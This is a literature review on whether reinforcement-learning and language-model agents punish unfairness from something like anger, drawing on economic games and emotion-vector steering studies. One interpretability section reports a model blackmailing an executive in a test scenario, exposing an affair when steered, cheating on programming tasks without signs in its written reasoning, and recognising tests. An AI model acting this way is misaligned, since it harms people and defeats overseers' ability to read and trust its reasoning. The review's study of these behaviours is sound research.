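Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, identify a problem that arises when agents differ from the start. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and always gets 5 extra years. If that prisoner betrays a loyal partner, he serves 5 years and the partner serves 3. The formula treats the betrayed partner as unfairly ahead. An agent in the convict's position could then learn to defect even more, because defecting narrows the gap between their sentences.

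They suggest comparing how well each agent is doing relative to its own best and worst results so far. The convict's 5 years are the best he could get and the partner's 3 years are the worst, so the adjusted comparison correctly treats the convict as better off. Agents that used this comparison, together with some other changes, learned to cooperate faster in unequal games. Some such adjustment seems necessary for a group of agents with different budgets or abilities, because otherwise the weaker agents will punish the stronger ones for being strong.

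Simulated emotions can also build a sense of fairness into an agent's reward. *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in social dilemmas* (Yu, Zhang and Ren, 2013) describes agents that appraise their own wellbeing and the fairness of their situation, and use the resulting emotions as rewards. A later paper, *Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in spatial social dilemmas* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), places such agents in networks where each interacts only with its neighbours. Cooperation reached high levels under some conditions, but this depended heavily on the shape of the network and the mix of agents. The emotions changed what the agents learned from cooperating and defecting but did not lead them to give up reward to fine others, so this work supports fairness as a motive but provides little evidence about punishment.

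### Paying agents to punish

Some learning agents cooperate without any sense of fairness. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of simple learners in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate when they change their estimates slowly and give a lot of weight to the future. They tend to defect if either condition fails. This fits with grim trigger, which also requires patience.

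Cooperation is harder to achieve in larger populations with changing partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, had populations of five agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. When the agents could see one another's reputations and past moves but could not punish one another or choose their partners, they all ended up defecting.

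Dasgupta and Musolesi then added punishment. Under direct punishment, the two players decided whether to punish each other. Under third-party punishment, two uninvolved agents made that decision. In some populations, agents could also choose their partners by reputation. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised the punisher's reputation by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.

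Punishing took 10 units from the punisher and only 3 from the target, whereas the target usually loses more. An agent that punished a defector also received a reward. When the reward was 7 units, the punisher lost 3 overall, and no population learned to punish or cooperate. A good reputation was supposed to make up for this loss by attracting better partners, but it didn't. When the reward was 12 units, the punisher gained 2 overall, and every population learned to punish and cooperate.

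| Type of punishment | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | High, but lowest of the three | Highest | Widespread early, then almost none |
| Third-party | Higher | In between | Continued to the end |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Continued to the end |

In populations with direct punishment, agents punished cooperators so often for roughly the first 140 episodes that cooperating had little benefit. They then learned that punishing defectors was rewarding, which was easy to learn because there were so many defectors. Cooperation rose sharply at around episode 350, and by episode 475 these populations were punishing less than any others. When agents could also choose their partners, about 10% still defected at the end, because with so little punishment they had little reason to change.

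Third-party punishers reached high cooperation sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that they therefore met too few defectors to fully learn whom not to punish. Allowing both kinds of punishment doubled the opportunities to punish the wrong agents, which is why those populations cooperated most and earned least. The general pattern was similar in populations of up to 30 agents.

It is hard to say whether these agents have an anger-like disposition, because Dasgupta and Musolesi describe the 12-unit reward for justified punishment as either an internal satisfaction or an outside payment, such as the right to seize a wrongdoer's property. If the reward is internal, the agent gives up 10 units of real payoff for the satisfaction of seeing a defector lose 3, much as an angry person does. If the reward is an outside payment, the agent is more like a bounty hunter. The simulation runs identically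 in both cases, but each justified punishment costs the group 1 unit if the reward comes from outside and 13 if it is only a feeling. Populations using direct punishment would probably still earn the most, since they ended up punishing least.

### Learning whom to punish

An agent that has a motive to punish must still learn how to punish and whom to target. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied this learning with agents that eat berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. The poison takes effect after 100 steps, and from then on every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point.

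In some populations, eating the poisonous colour was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo appeared to the others in a different colour, and anyone who then hit it with a punishing beam gained a net 15 points, after a 20-point deduction. An agent that hit an innocent one lost 20 points. Either way, the target lost 35. In other populations, a harmless colour was also taboo, with the same penalties. Köster and colleagues call this second taboo a silly rule.

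Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too long after they ate the berry. With a taboo, they learned in a fixed order. They stopped shooting at random, then became good at hitting offenders, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berries. Avoidance came last because agents could not learn from the threat of punishment until punishers could hit offenders reliably.

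The silly rule helped because it gave the agents more practice. Populations with both taboos avoided poison better than those with only the useful one. Once they had learned to punish only offenders, they also kept doing so, whereas some populations with a single taboo went back to shooting innocent agents. But the gain in total earnings appeared in the middle of training and then faded, probably because enforcing a pointless rule keeps wasting points.

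This may also explain why populations with third-party punishment in Dasgupta and Musolesi's study kept punishing cooperators, since they began cooperating too soon to get enough practice with offenders. A developer could provide that practice by training agents with simulated offenders before they start working together. But the berry game only shows how agents learn to enforce a rule, not whether enforcement makes them cooperate. It isn't a social dilemma, because berries are plentiful and avoiding poison is in each agent's own interest.

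Köster and colleagues also supplied the rules. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead had agents learn what the group punishes. Their agents can see every act of punishment in the group. Each agent trains a classifier, a small network that predicts from what the agent currently sees whether the group would punish the agent in front of it. The agent gets a bonus for punishing when the classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty, normally twice as large, for punishing when it doesn't.

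An agent's internal urge to punish behaviour that its group condemns is closer to anger than envy is, since the urge applies whether or not the offender is richer. The agent gets no points in the game for following it.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games where a group does well only if it agrees on a plan and enough members do the work. In one, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and berries grow faster when more of them are the same colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. In the other, a version of Cleanup, the agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove. Groups with the urge to punish coordinated better than ordinary learners in both games and earned more, even after subtracting the harm that punishment did. They punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the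 cleaning game, so the gain must have come from whom they punished.

Some groups settled on blue, the colour nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early in training and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned this habit and the bonus reinforced it. Boyd and Richerson's model allows for this kind of norm. The classifiers had to stop learning at a fixed point in training. When they kept learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell, perhaps because agents forgot how to treat an offence that had become rare.

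A closely related method did badly in later tests. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), two agents given a bonus for following the group's pattern of punishment ended up punishing every action, because the bonus was worth more to them than the game's rewards. A built-in urge to punish has to be weak enough that an agent still prefers to do its task.

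### Separating the disposition from the option to punish

Tang and colleagues also tested whether agents need a built-in urge by giving ordinary learners a punishing action in four games. The agents kept behaving selfishly. They didn't discover how to punish usefully, so they never learned to fear punishment. This agrees with what Dasgupta and Musolesi found when punishing left the punisher with a net loss of reward.

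Their own method makes punishment almost automatic, since a rule triggers it and the agent doesn't choose. Each agent first trains a network to recognise which actions by others would reduce its own reward most. When another agent takes such an action, the rule lowers the offender's reward in proportion to the harm and lowers the punisher's reward by the same amount. If punishing a particular agent hasn't reduced its offences, the rule triggers punishment of that agent less often.

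| Game | Group's reward with the trained detector | With an untrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 |

These totals leave out fees and fines, so they measure cooperation rather than wealth. The comparison still shows how much the results depend on punishing the right agent. Removing the adjustment for unsuccessful punishment made almost no difference when the agents played one another, and the Coin Game score was 24.6 either way. The adjustment mattered only against opponents that never changed their behaviour, because an agent without it kept incurring fees for punishment that had no effect.

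In the two-player Coin Game, punishing takes as much reward from the punisher as from the punished, so an envious agent could not use it to narrow the gap between them. The reflex still works because it responds to harm. This is some of the best evidence that an anger-like trigger can make learning agents cooperate when the option to punish alone does not, although the agent reacts to being harmed, regardless of whether anyone behaved unfairly.

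None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of disliking unfairness from the effect of being able to punish. Hughes and colleagues gave the fining beam to every agent, including the ordinary ones without this dislike, and didn't run either game without the beam. A better experiment would train four kinds of group on Harvest and record each group's earnings after fees and fines.

| | No beam | Beam |
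|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | A | B |
| Agents that dislike being behind | C | D |

Ordinary agents gain B − A from being able to punish. When nobody can punish, the disposition changes the outcome by C − A, which could well be negative, since an envious agent without a beam can catch up only by eating faster. The disposition adds (D − C) − (B − A) by making agents use the beam. Hughes and colleagues measured D − B, which combines this gain with any effect of envy on the agents' own eating.

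The experiment should vary the number of envious agents from one to all of them, because one was enough in Hughes and colleagues' experiment, while a full group of seven ruined itself in the later test. It should also test fines of both 3 and 50, since the formula predicts that a lone envious agent in a group of five won't impose the smaller one. In a final set of groups, the game would fine ordinary agents for overharvesting as often as the envious agents did in D, but without charging anyone a fee. If those groups conserved their apples just as well, the fines would explain the cooperation, and a developer could supply them without making any agent envious.

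## Whether language models punish from something like anger

Designers give reinforcement-learning agents a dislike of unfairness by writing it into the reward. Language models may not need this, because they learn from human text, in which people who encounter unfairness often get angry and retaliate. A model that has learned to write like such people may also have learned to give up some of its own payoff to punish others, as they do.

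### Telling a model to be angry

In early experiments, researchers told the model which emotion to have. For *EAI* (2024), Mozikov, Severin and colleagues put one of five emotions into the opening instructions for models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and LLaMA 2, then had them play several games. In some prompts they gave no reason for the emotion, and in others they attributed it to the other player or to an outside event.

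With English prompts, anger made all eleven models accept fewer offers in the ultimatum game. Disgust had the same effect on all of them and sadness on nearly all, so the models were probably reacting to negative emotion in general. Anger also led to more defection in the prisoner's dilemma and pushed the commercial models towards free riding in a public goods game. Drouvelis and Grosskopf found that angry people also punished more but contributed less.

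A model that acts angry after being told to be angry may just be following the instruction. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared emotion prompts with steering, which means adding a direction associated with an emotion to the model's internal activity while it runs. Their models chose between a sure sum of money and a gamble. After a prompt about mild fear, the model never gambled, however good the odds. In one example of its reasoning, it calculates that the gamble is worth more but declines it because the user wants it to show fear. Steering towards fear made the model more cautious, but it still responded to the odds. The effect of steering was smaller and less reliable than that of prompting.

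Telling a model to be angry therefore mostly shows how it predicts an angry character would behave. A better test would leave the emotion out of the prompt, so that any anger came from the model itself.

### A game with nothing to gain

Liu and colleagues designed such a test around third-party punishment. Two players have earned 30 points together, and one of them, the allocator, divides the points. The split is either 15:15 or one of five unequal ones, from 16:14 to 20:10 in the allocator's favour. An observer with 10 points of its own can accept the split or pay a fee to wipe out the allocator's share, leaving the other player's share unchanged. The fee varies from 0 to 9 points, and the observer faces every combination of split and fee once, each time with a new pair of players. Since it never meets anyone twice, it has no strategic reason to punish.

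After seeing the split, and again after deciding, the observer rates its emotional state from −100 to 100 on valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is). The researchers chose numbers so that words such as "angry" would not suggest an answer.

In the first study, 1,017 people played this game, along with 1,017 agents from each of four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The last two are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. A second study added 142 people and tested the agents without emotion reports. Together, the studies covered 796,100 decisions by 4,068 agents and 1,159 people. The large number of agents makes the results precise, but only for these four models.

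All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models accepted a 15:15 split but punished a 16:14 split almost every time, so their punishment rate could hardly rise for more unequal splits.

Envy cannot easily explain this jump. With either split, the observer's gaps to the other two players add up to 10 points. If the observer punishes the allocator without losing points itself, it ends up 5 points behind the other player after a 15:15 split and 4 points behind after a 16:14 split. An agent that only disliked being behind would treat the two cases almost alike. An agent that wanted the other two players to be equal would leave the 16:14 split alone, because punishing the allocator turns a gap of 2 points into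 a gap of 14. The models seem to have enforced a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment.

For people, raising the fee for punishing by about 3 points cut the odds of punishment by more than half. The fee had a weaker effect on the models, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when the fee was high.

This behaviour passes the basic test for an anger-like punishment disposition, since the agents punished unfair splits, gave up points to do so and could gain nothing later. But the points were only numbers in a prompt, and a model can't buy anything with them, so giving up 9 points may mean no more to it than giving up 1. The people also had little at stake, because each point was worth 0.01 yuan and the highest fee was about one US cent. They still punished less as the fee rose, so small stakes alone don't make an observer ignore the fee. Perhaps people are more inclined than models to treat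 game points as worth keeping, even when the points are nearly worthless.

An agent working for a company would pay for punishment from its owner's budget. If it ignores fees in a game because the points aren't really its own, it might also ignore them when it is spending the company's money.

### Emotion when punishment is expensive

After unfair splits, the models reported emotions between 19 and 48 points less pleasant than people did. In three of the four models, these reports also predicted punishment better than people's reports did. With the fee held constant, the correlation between reported pleasantness and punishment was −0.19 for people and −0.73 for o3-mini. These three models, like people, reported feeling better after punishing than after accepting an unfair split.

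GPT-3.5 was the exception. It reported unpleasant emotions even after fair splits, and it reported feeling worse after punishing than after accepting. Its odds of punishing were still about 35 times those of people, so a model can punish heavily even when its punishment has no sensible connection to the emotions it reports.

Liu and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect of unfairness on punishment was explained by the reported emotion. They expected unfair splits to lead to reports of more unpleasant emotion, which would lead to punishment. The table shows the size of this indirect effect at different fees.

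| | Low fee | Average fee | High fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| o3-mini | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

As punishment became more expensive, the link through emotion weakened in people but grew stronger in the two reasoning models. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that simulated emotion overrides cost in the models when the two conflict.

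The pattern could also arise without any such override. If a model punishes nearly every unfair split when the fee is low, its choices vary little, so its emotion reports can't predict much. At higher fees it sometimes accepts, so the reports can be linked to its choices. DeepSeek-R1's indirect effect was also small at every fee, and at a high fee it only matched people's effect at an average fee. The increase in o3-mini is more striking, because its effect started at the human level and tripled.

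### What asking for an emotion does

To test whether emotion causes punishment, Liu and colleagues had the same agents play again without reporting emotions. People and models both punished more when they had to report their emotions. The table compares the size of this effect with how closely each group's punishment followed its reported emotions. The odds in the last column are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

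| | Correlation between valence and punishment | Change in odds of punishment when asked to report |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | about 2 times |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | about 170 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | about 11 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | about 5 times |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | about 2 times |

If the question worked by drawing out an emotion, one would expect it to have the largest effect on the models whose punishment follows their reported emotions most closely. The last column shows the opposite order among the four models. GPT-3.5's punishment had the least to do with its reported emotions, yet the question affected it by far the most. The punishment of o3-mini followed its reports most closely, but asking for them made little difference. It may be that o3-mini already takes emotion into account without being asked, but that doesn't explain why the question affected GPT-3.5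 so much.

Answering any question might have encouraged punishment, perhaps by making the observer think about the split for longer. Liu and colleagues therefore had 66 people solve simple sums and mark the answers on the same grid instead of reporting emotions. The sums did not change how much these people punished, while the emotion question made a separate group punish more. The paper reports results of this comparison only for people, so any extra question may have made the models stricter.

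Reporting a negative valence could itself make a language model punish, even if nothing resembling an emotion existed before the report. The model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything already written. Once an agent has written that its valence is −80, it is continuing a text whose author has just said they are very upset, and in human writing such people often retaliate.

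Liu and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that writing an emotion report affects the model's choice, but much weaker evidence that the report describes a state the model was in before writing it. They argue that the behaviour isn't merely a pattern inherited from the training text, because it changed when they changed the question. But a model that had learned such a pattern would also behave differently when the question changed.

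Editing the report would distinguish between the two explanations. For example, after a model writes −80 in response to an unfair split, the experimenter could change the number to +40 before the model chooses whether to punish. Punishment should fall if the written number drives the choice, and stay about the same if the number only describes a state that already exists.

A free rider deciding whether to contribute only needs to know whether the agent will punish it. A developer has more reason to care what causes the punishment, because if the written report causes it, adding one question to a prompt could make a tolerant agent strict.

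The agents' instructions may also have influenced them. Each agent received a real participant's profile, including scores for sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity, so both subjects were in its prompt before the game began. Agents without these profiles behaved less like people, which suggests that the profiles had an effect.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues collected their data in June and July 2025, and the newest of the four models they tested dates from May 2025. There seems to be no published replication on models released in 2026, and behaviour in games can change greatly from one release to the next.

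*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose in Google's Flash models from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so GPT-5 Nano's low rate partly reflects its size. These figures are for cooperation, but there is little reason to think punishment is more stable.

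The closest later test of moral disapproval supports the all-or-nothing pattern in one model but not in another. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models could send money to someone who had made either a "Bayesian" judgement, which takes differences between groups into account, or an egalitarian one. People sent a median of 0 cents to the Bayesian judge and 15 cents to the egalitarian. Claude sent exactly these amounts every time, while GPT-4o nearly always sent 15 cents to both. This was not a test of costly punishment, because withholding a gift is much easier than paying a fee to destroy someone's earnings. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, where models did have to pay to punish, most did so in group play, but two small Qwen3 models never did.

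### Finding anger inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues extracted a direction, or vector, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words, including "angry", "indignant", "vengeful" and "spiteful", using 1,200 short stories per word. They removed from each vector the main patterns of activity that appeared in emotionally neutral text, because these could have come from something other than emotion. They could then measure how strongly a vector was active while the model read or wrote, without relying on what the model wrote about itself. They could also use the vector to steer the model.

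The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the dose, from a safe number to a dangerous one, made the vector for terror more active. The vectors differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, the same two scales that Liu and colleagues used. This makes it more plausible that a model's numerical reports could reflect something inside it, although nobody has compared the reports with the vectors in the punishment game. Reports on these scales also do not distinguish anger from fear, because both are unpleasant and intense.

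Steering changed the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of 303 means that the model would choose an activity about 15% of the time over one it had previously liked equally. Across 35 emotions, vectors that were naturally more active for preferred activities also tended to raise preference more when added (r = 0.85).

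In at least one case that resembles third-party punishment, a user asked for ways to get more engagement from young, low-income players who were spending heavily on a game of chance. The anger vector was active while the model reasoned about how this would exploit the players, and the model refused to help, although nobody had harmed the model itself. But refusing a request is different from paying to punish the person who made it, and this example does not show that the anger vector caused the refusal.

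The blackmail test gives causal evidence, though about a different kind of harm. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. The researchers measured steering strength as a fraction of the typical size of the model's internal activity. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength reduced it to zero. Steering with anger had its greatest effect at about 0.025. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company in an outburst.

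Frank's argument for anger depends on the offender knowing in advance that misbehaviour will make someone angry. The strongly angered model harmed the executive without threatening him first, so he had no chance to change his plans. Anger that strong might make an agent's threats more believable, but only if the agent still makes them before acting.

The study also suggests that other agents could not reliably detect a model's state from its words. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Cheating rose from about 5% when they suppressed the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they strengthened it, yet the steered model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. If anger can work the same way, an agent could be prone to punish others without sounding angry, which would leave them without warning.

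The developer also has some influence over how angry an assistant is. Training the raw model to be an assistant made the vectors for "spiteful" and "obstinate" less active and those for "brooding" and "gloomy" more active.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the study, argues that human emotions reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as well as altering what someone says, and reports no comparable change in Claude. This is a reasonable objection to calling the vectors emotions. It has less force against an anger-like punishment disposition, which requires only that unfairness makes the agent accept a loss to punish. Neither the study nor the critique tested that directly.

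### Steering models in games

The closest study to such a test used much smaller models. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models towards six emotions in seven kinds of game, including the ultimatum game. They presented the games as situations from the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and ordinary jobs.

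If y₀ is a model's normal choice, yₑ its choice under emotion e, and R the range of possible choices, then the two measures are

total shift = average of |yₑ − y₀| / R

human-like shift = average of d × (yₑ − y₀) / R,

where d is 1 or −1 depending on which way human studies suggest the emotion should move the choice, and 0 if they suggest no direction. A model that changes its choices at random can have a large total shift, but its human-like shift will be close to zero.

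Responders in the ultimatum game gave the most human-like results. When the models reasoned before choosing, Qwen2.5-0.5B shifted by 0.32 in the human direction and Zamba2-2.7B by 0.34, or about a third of the range. Gemma-3-4B changed its choices by about a quarter of the range, but its shift in the human direction was almost exactly zero. Averaged over all the games, no model moved more than about 7% of the range in the human direction.

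Lin and colleagues also steered the models with random vectors, which moved choices about as much as the emotion vectors did. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the total shift was 40% of the range with random vectors and 39% with emotion vectors. The two differed only in the human-like shift, which was 6% with emotion vectors and less than 1% with random vectors. Most of the effect of steering these models therefore seems to come from the disturbance itself. A researcher who compared an "angry" model only with a normal one would easily mistake this disturbance for anger.

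The paper also describes reversals of the human pattern in an escalation game, where players keep bidding to avoid losing what they have already bid. These reversals are only about −0.015, so it would be more accurate to say that emotion had no consistent effect there.

In 18 of the 23 models, steering moved choices further when the model reasoned first. In the Qwen3 models, longer reasoning came with more emotional words and larger shifts. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias can grow with each step of reasoning. They reduced the effect slightly by training a simple program to flag emotional reasoning and asking the model to reconsider, which lowered the total shift for Qwen3-4B from 0.239 to 0.221. Developers therefore can't rely on reasoning to keep an agent from taking damaging revenge, at least with small models.

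### Grudges without a lasting mood

A person who stays angry at a free rider may still punish them weeks later. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a comparable lasting state in Claude. The emotion vectors are local, meaning they track whichever emotion matters for the passage the model is reading or about to write, so the active emotion changes when the subject does.

The researchers also looked for a lasting state directly. They wrote dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else, and trained a detector to identify the hidden emotion from the model's activity. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers concluded it had probably learned quirks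 of the dialogues. They could not rule out a lasting state stored in a form their methods miss.

A model can behave as if it held a grudge without holding one, because it can look back at earlier text. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model a passage about two people with different emotions. When the passage returned to one of them, the model's representation of that person's emotion became active again. An agent that reads about an old offence might likewise react to the offender afresh each time. However, the test concerned emotions described in the text, and nobody has tested an agent's own reaction to someone who wronged it.

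If grudges work this way, they last as long as the record of the offence. Suppose one agent free rides in round 3 and another fines it. By round 40, a person might have forgotten the details but still resent the offender, or might remember everything and no longer care. The fining agent's reaction would depend on its notes. If a summary of the early rounds leaves out the offence, the grudge disappears at once. If the summary describes the offender as a cheat, the reaction may be as strong in round 40 as in round 3, even if the offender has contributed fully since.

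A developer could therefore make agents forgiving by deleting old offences from their notes, or recording later good behaviour alongside the offences. But copying the notes to a new agent could also pass on the grudge, and anyone able to edit them could create a grudge against an agent that had done nothing wrong.

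## Whether groups of language-model agents cooperate better when they can punish

Liu and colleagues found that a single language model will often pay to punish any unequal split it sees. In a group, such punishment helps only if the other agents respond by contributing more and the extra contributions are worth more than the fees and fines. Researchers have mostly tested this by having language models play public goods games designed for people.

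### Groups that preferred rewards

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven agents, all running the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picked a community and played the public goods game there with the usual 20 tokens and multiplier of 1.6. Each agent also received 20 extra tokens. In the community with sanctions, it could spend 1 of these to fine another agent 3 tokens or to reward another agent with 1.

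The agents could not talk. The software also gave them new labels every round, so they could not build a reputation or pursue the same free rider across rounds.

A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a token spent on punishment destroys 4. Agents that contribute c tokens on average should therefore earn 40 + 0.6c per round if nobody punishes. The last column of the table gives this figure for comparison with their actual earnings.

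| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Earnings if nobody had punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% (at the end) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
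| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 43.2 |

People punished about five times for every three rewards they gave. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and the most cooperative one, Llama-3.3-70B, gave about 17 rewards for each punishment. Llama's agents still punished a fair amount. Punishment lowered their earnings by 4.4 tokens a round, which implies that each agent spent about 1.1 tokens a round on punishing others, while GPT-4o's agents lost almost nothing to punishment.

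GPT-4o's groups contributed more than two thirds of their tokens with almost no punishment, which weakens the claim that punishment sustained the cooperation. The threat of punishment may still have mattered, since an effective threat makes punishment unnecessary and nearly all of GPT-4o's agents chose the community where others could fine them. In one round, a Llama agent explained that a large contribution might influence how the others used their rewards and punishments. It may have been trying to earn a reward, avoid a fine, or both. No group had to play without rewards and punishments, so the experiment cannot show how much these agents would have contributed without them.

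Comparing the two communities does not solve the problem, because the agents chose which one to join, and free riders could avoid the sanctions. Agents running o1-mini chose the community without sanctions 72% of the time. One of them reasoned that nothing there enforced cooperation, so contributing zero would maximise its payoff.

The sceptics' complaint applies to o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Its agents contributed well over half their tokens but earned 37 a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. This result and o1-preview's each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each. The experiments ran between January and March 2025, so all of these models are now dated.

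### Taking the option away

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* compares groups with and without punishment. It uses the four-player game from the 16-city experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, with agents running Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The table gives the average contribution in the tenth and final round. The last column shows how many more punishment points a member received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means the agents punished cooperators more than free riders.

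| Model size (billions of parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The option to punish raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens in the human data used for comparison, but lowered them at all six model sizes. If punishment made no difference, contributions would fall at all six sizes only about once in 64 attempts, so the direction of the effect is probably real for this family of models.

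The size of the effect is much less certain. Calling the sanction "points" instead of "deduction" cut the 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution from 10.3 tokens to 5.9, a change twice as large as the one from introducing punishment. Calling it "punishment" did not consistently lower contributions, so emotional charge doesn't seem to explain why the wording matters.

Three of the six models clearly punished cooperators more than free riders, and only the largest clearly punished free riders more. The study suggests that the smaller models punish the highest contributors by reflex, since two of them did so in the first round, before any agent had a history. But the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the game as a whole, which a simple reflex cannot explain. Which agents the models punished also changed with the wording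 of the prompt.

The agents showed almost no sign of revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. This is limited evidence of a calm temper, because the punishment prompt printed in the study's appendix lists only what each member contributed in the current round. An agent that had just lost 9 tokens to fines was not reminded of the loss, so it had no reason to retaliate.

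The printed prompts for the contribution decision do not mention a punishment stage either. If these were the prompts used, the agents may not have known they could be fined when they decided how much to contribute. The experiment would then be a poor test of deterrence, because it would measure the effect of fines on agents that had not been warned about them.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports results from the same game with a more varied set of small models. When punishment became available, final contributions fell in four models, by as much as 53% of the endowment, or more than 10 of the 20 tokens. The models that spent the most on punishment tended to show the largest falls, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Median spending on punishment was 2.5 tokens per agent per round. In a group of four, this destroys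 40 tokens a round, while full cooperation can add at most 48.

Part of the explanation may be that these models had little free riding to correct. Without punishment, people's contributions usually decline, but those of seven of the 11 models rose over the ten rounds, and Google's Gemma 2 reached 99% of the endowment. Punishment can hardly raise contributions that are already so high, which may also be why it lowered average efficiency among the fairly cooperative people Alsobay and colleagues recruited.

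A model may also correctly describe how punishment affects people without behaving that way itself. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turned 30 classic social experiments into simulations. The best model scored 0.847 for predicting the direction of each effect, but only 0.453 when agents had to produce the effect by interacting. So even if a model can summarise Fehr and Gächter's results, punishment may still have no effect in a group of agents that use it.

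An older experiment, by Vallinder and Hughes in 2024, had a more favourable result. Language models played a donor game, in which one agent gives up resources so that another receives twice as much. Only the highest earners survived to the next generation, and new agents could learn from their strategies. Letting agents give up some of their own resources to punish others raised the earnings of groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not of those running GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Selection may have helped, since it gives a group several generations to discard wasteful punishment. All three models are now out of date, and groups running the same model developed quite differently from one run to the next.

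### Reasoning models and mixed groups

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four developers. They ran each model 100 times in three games about cooperation and three about punishment.

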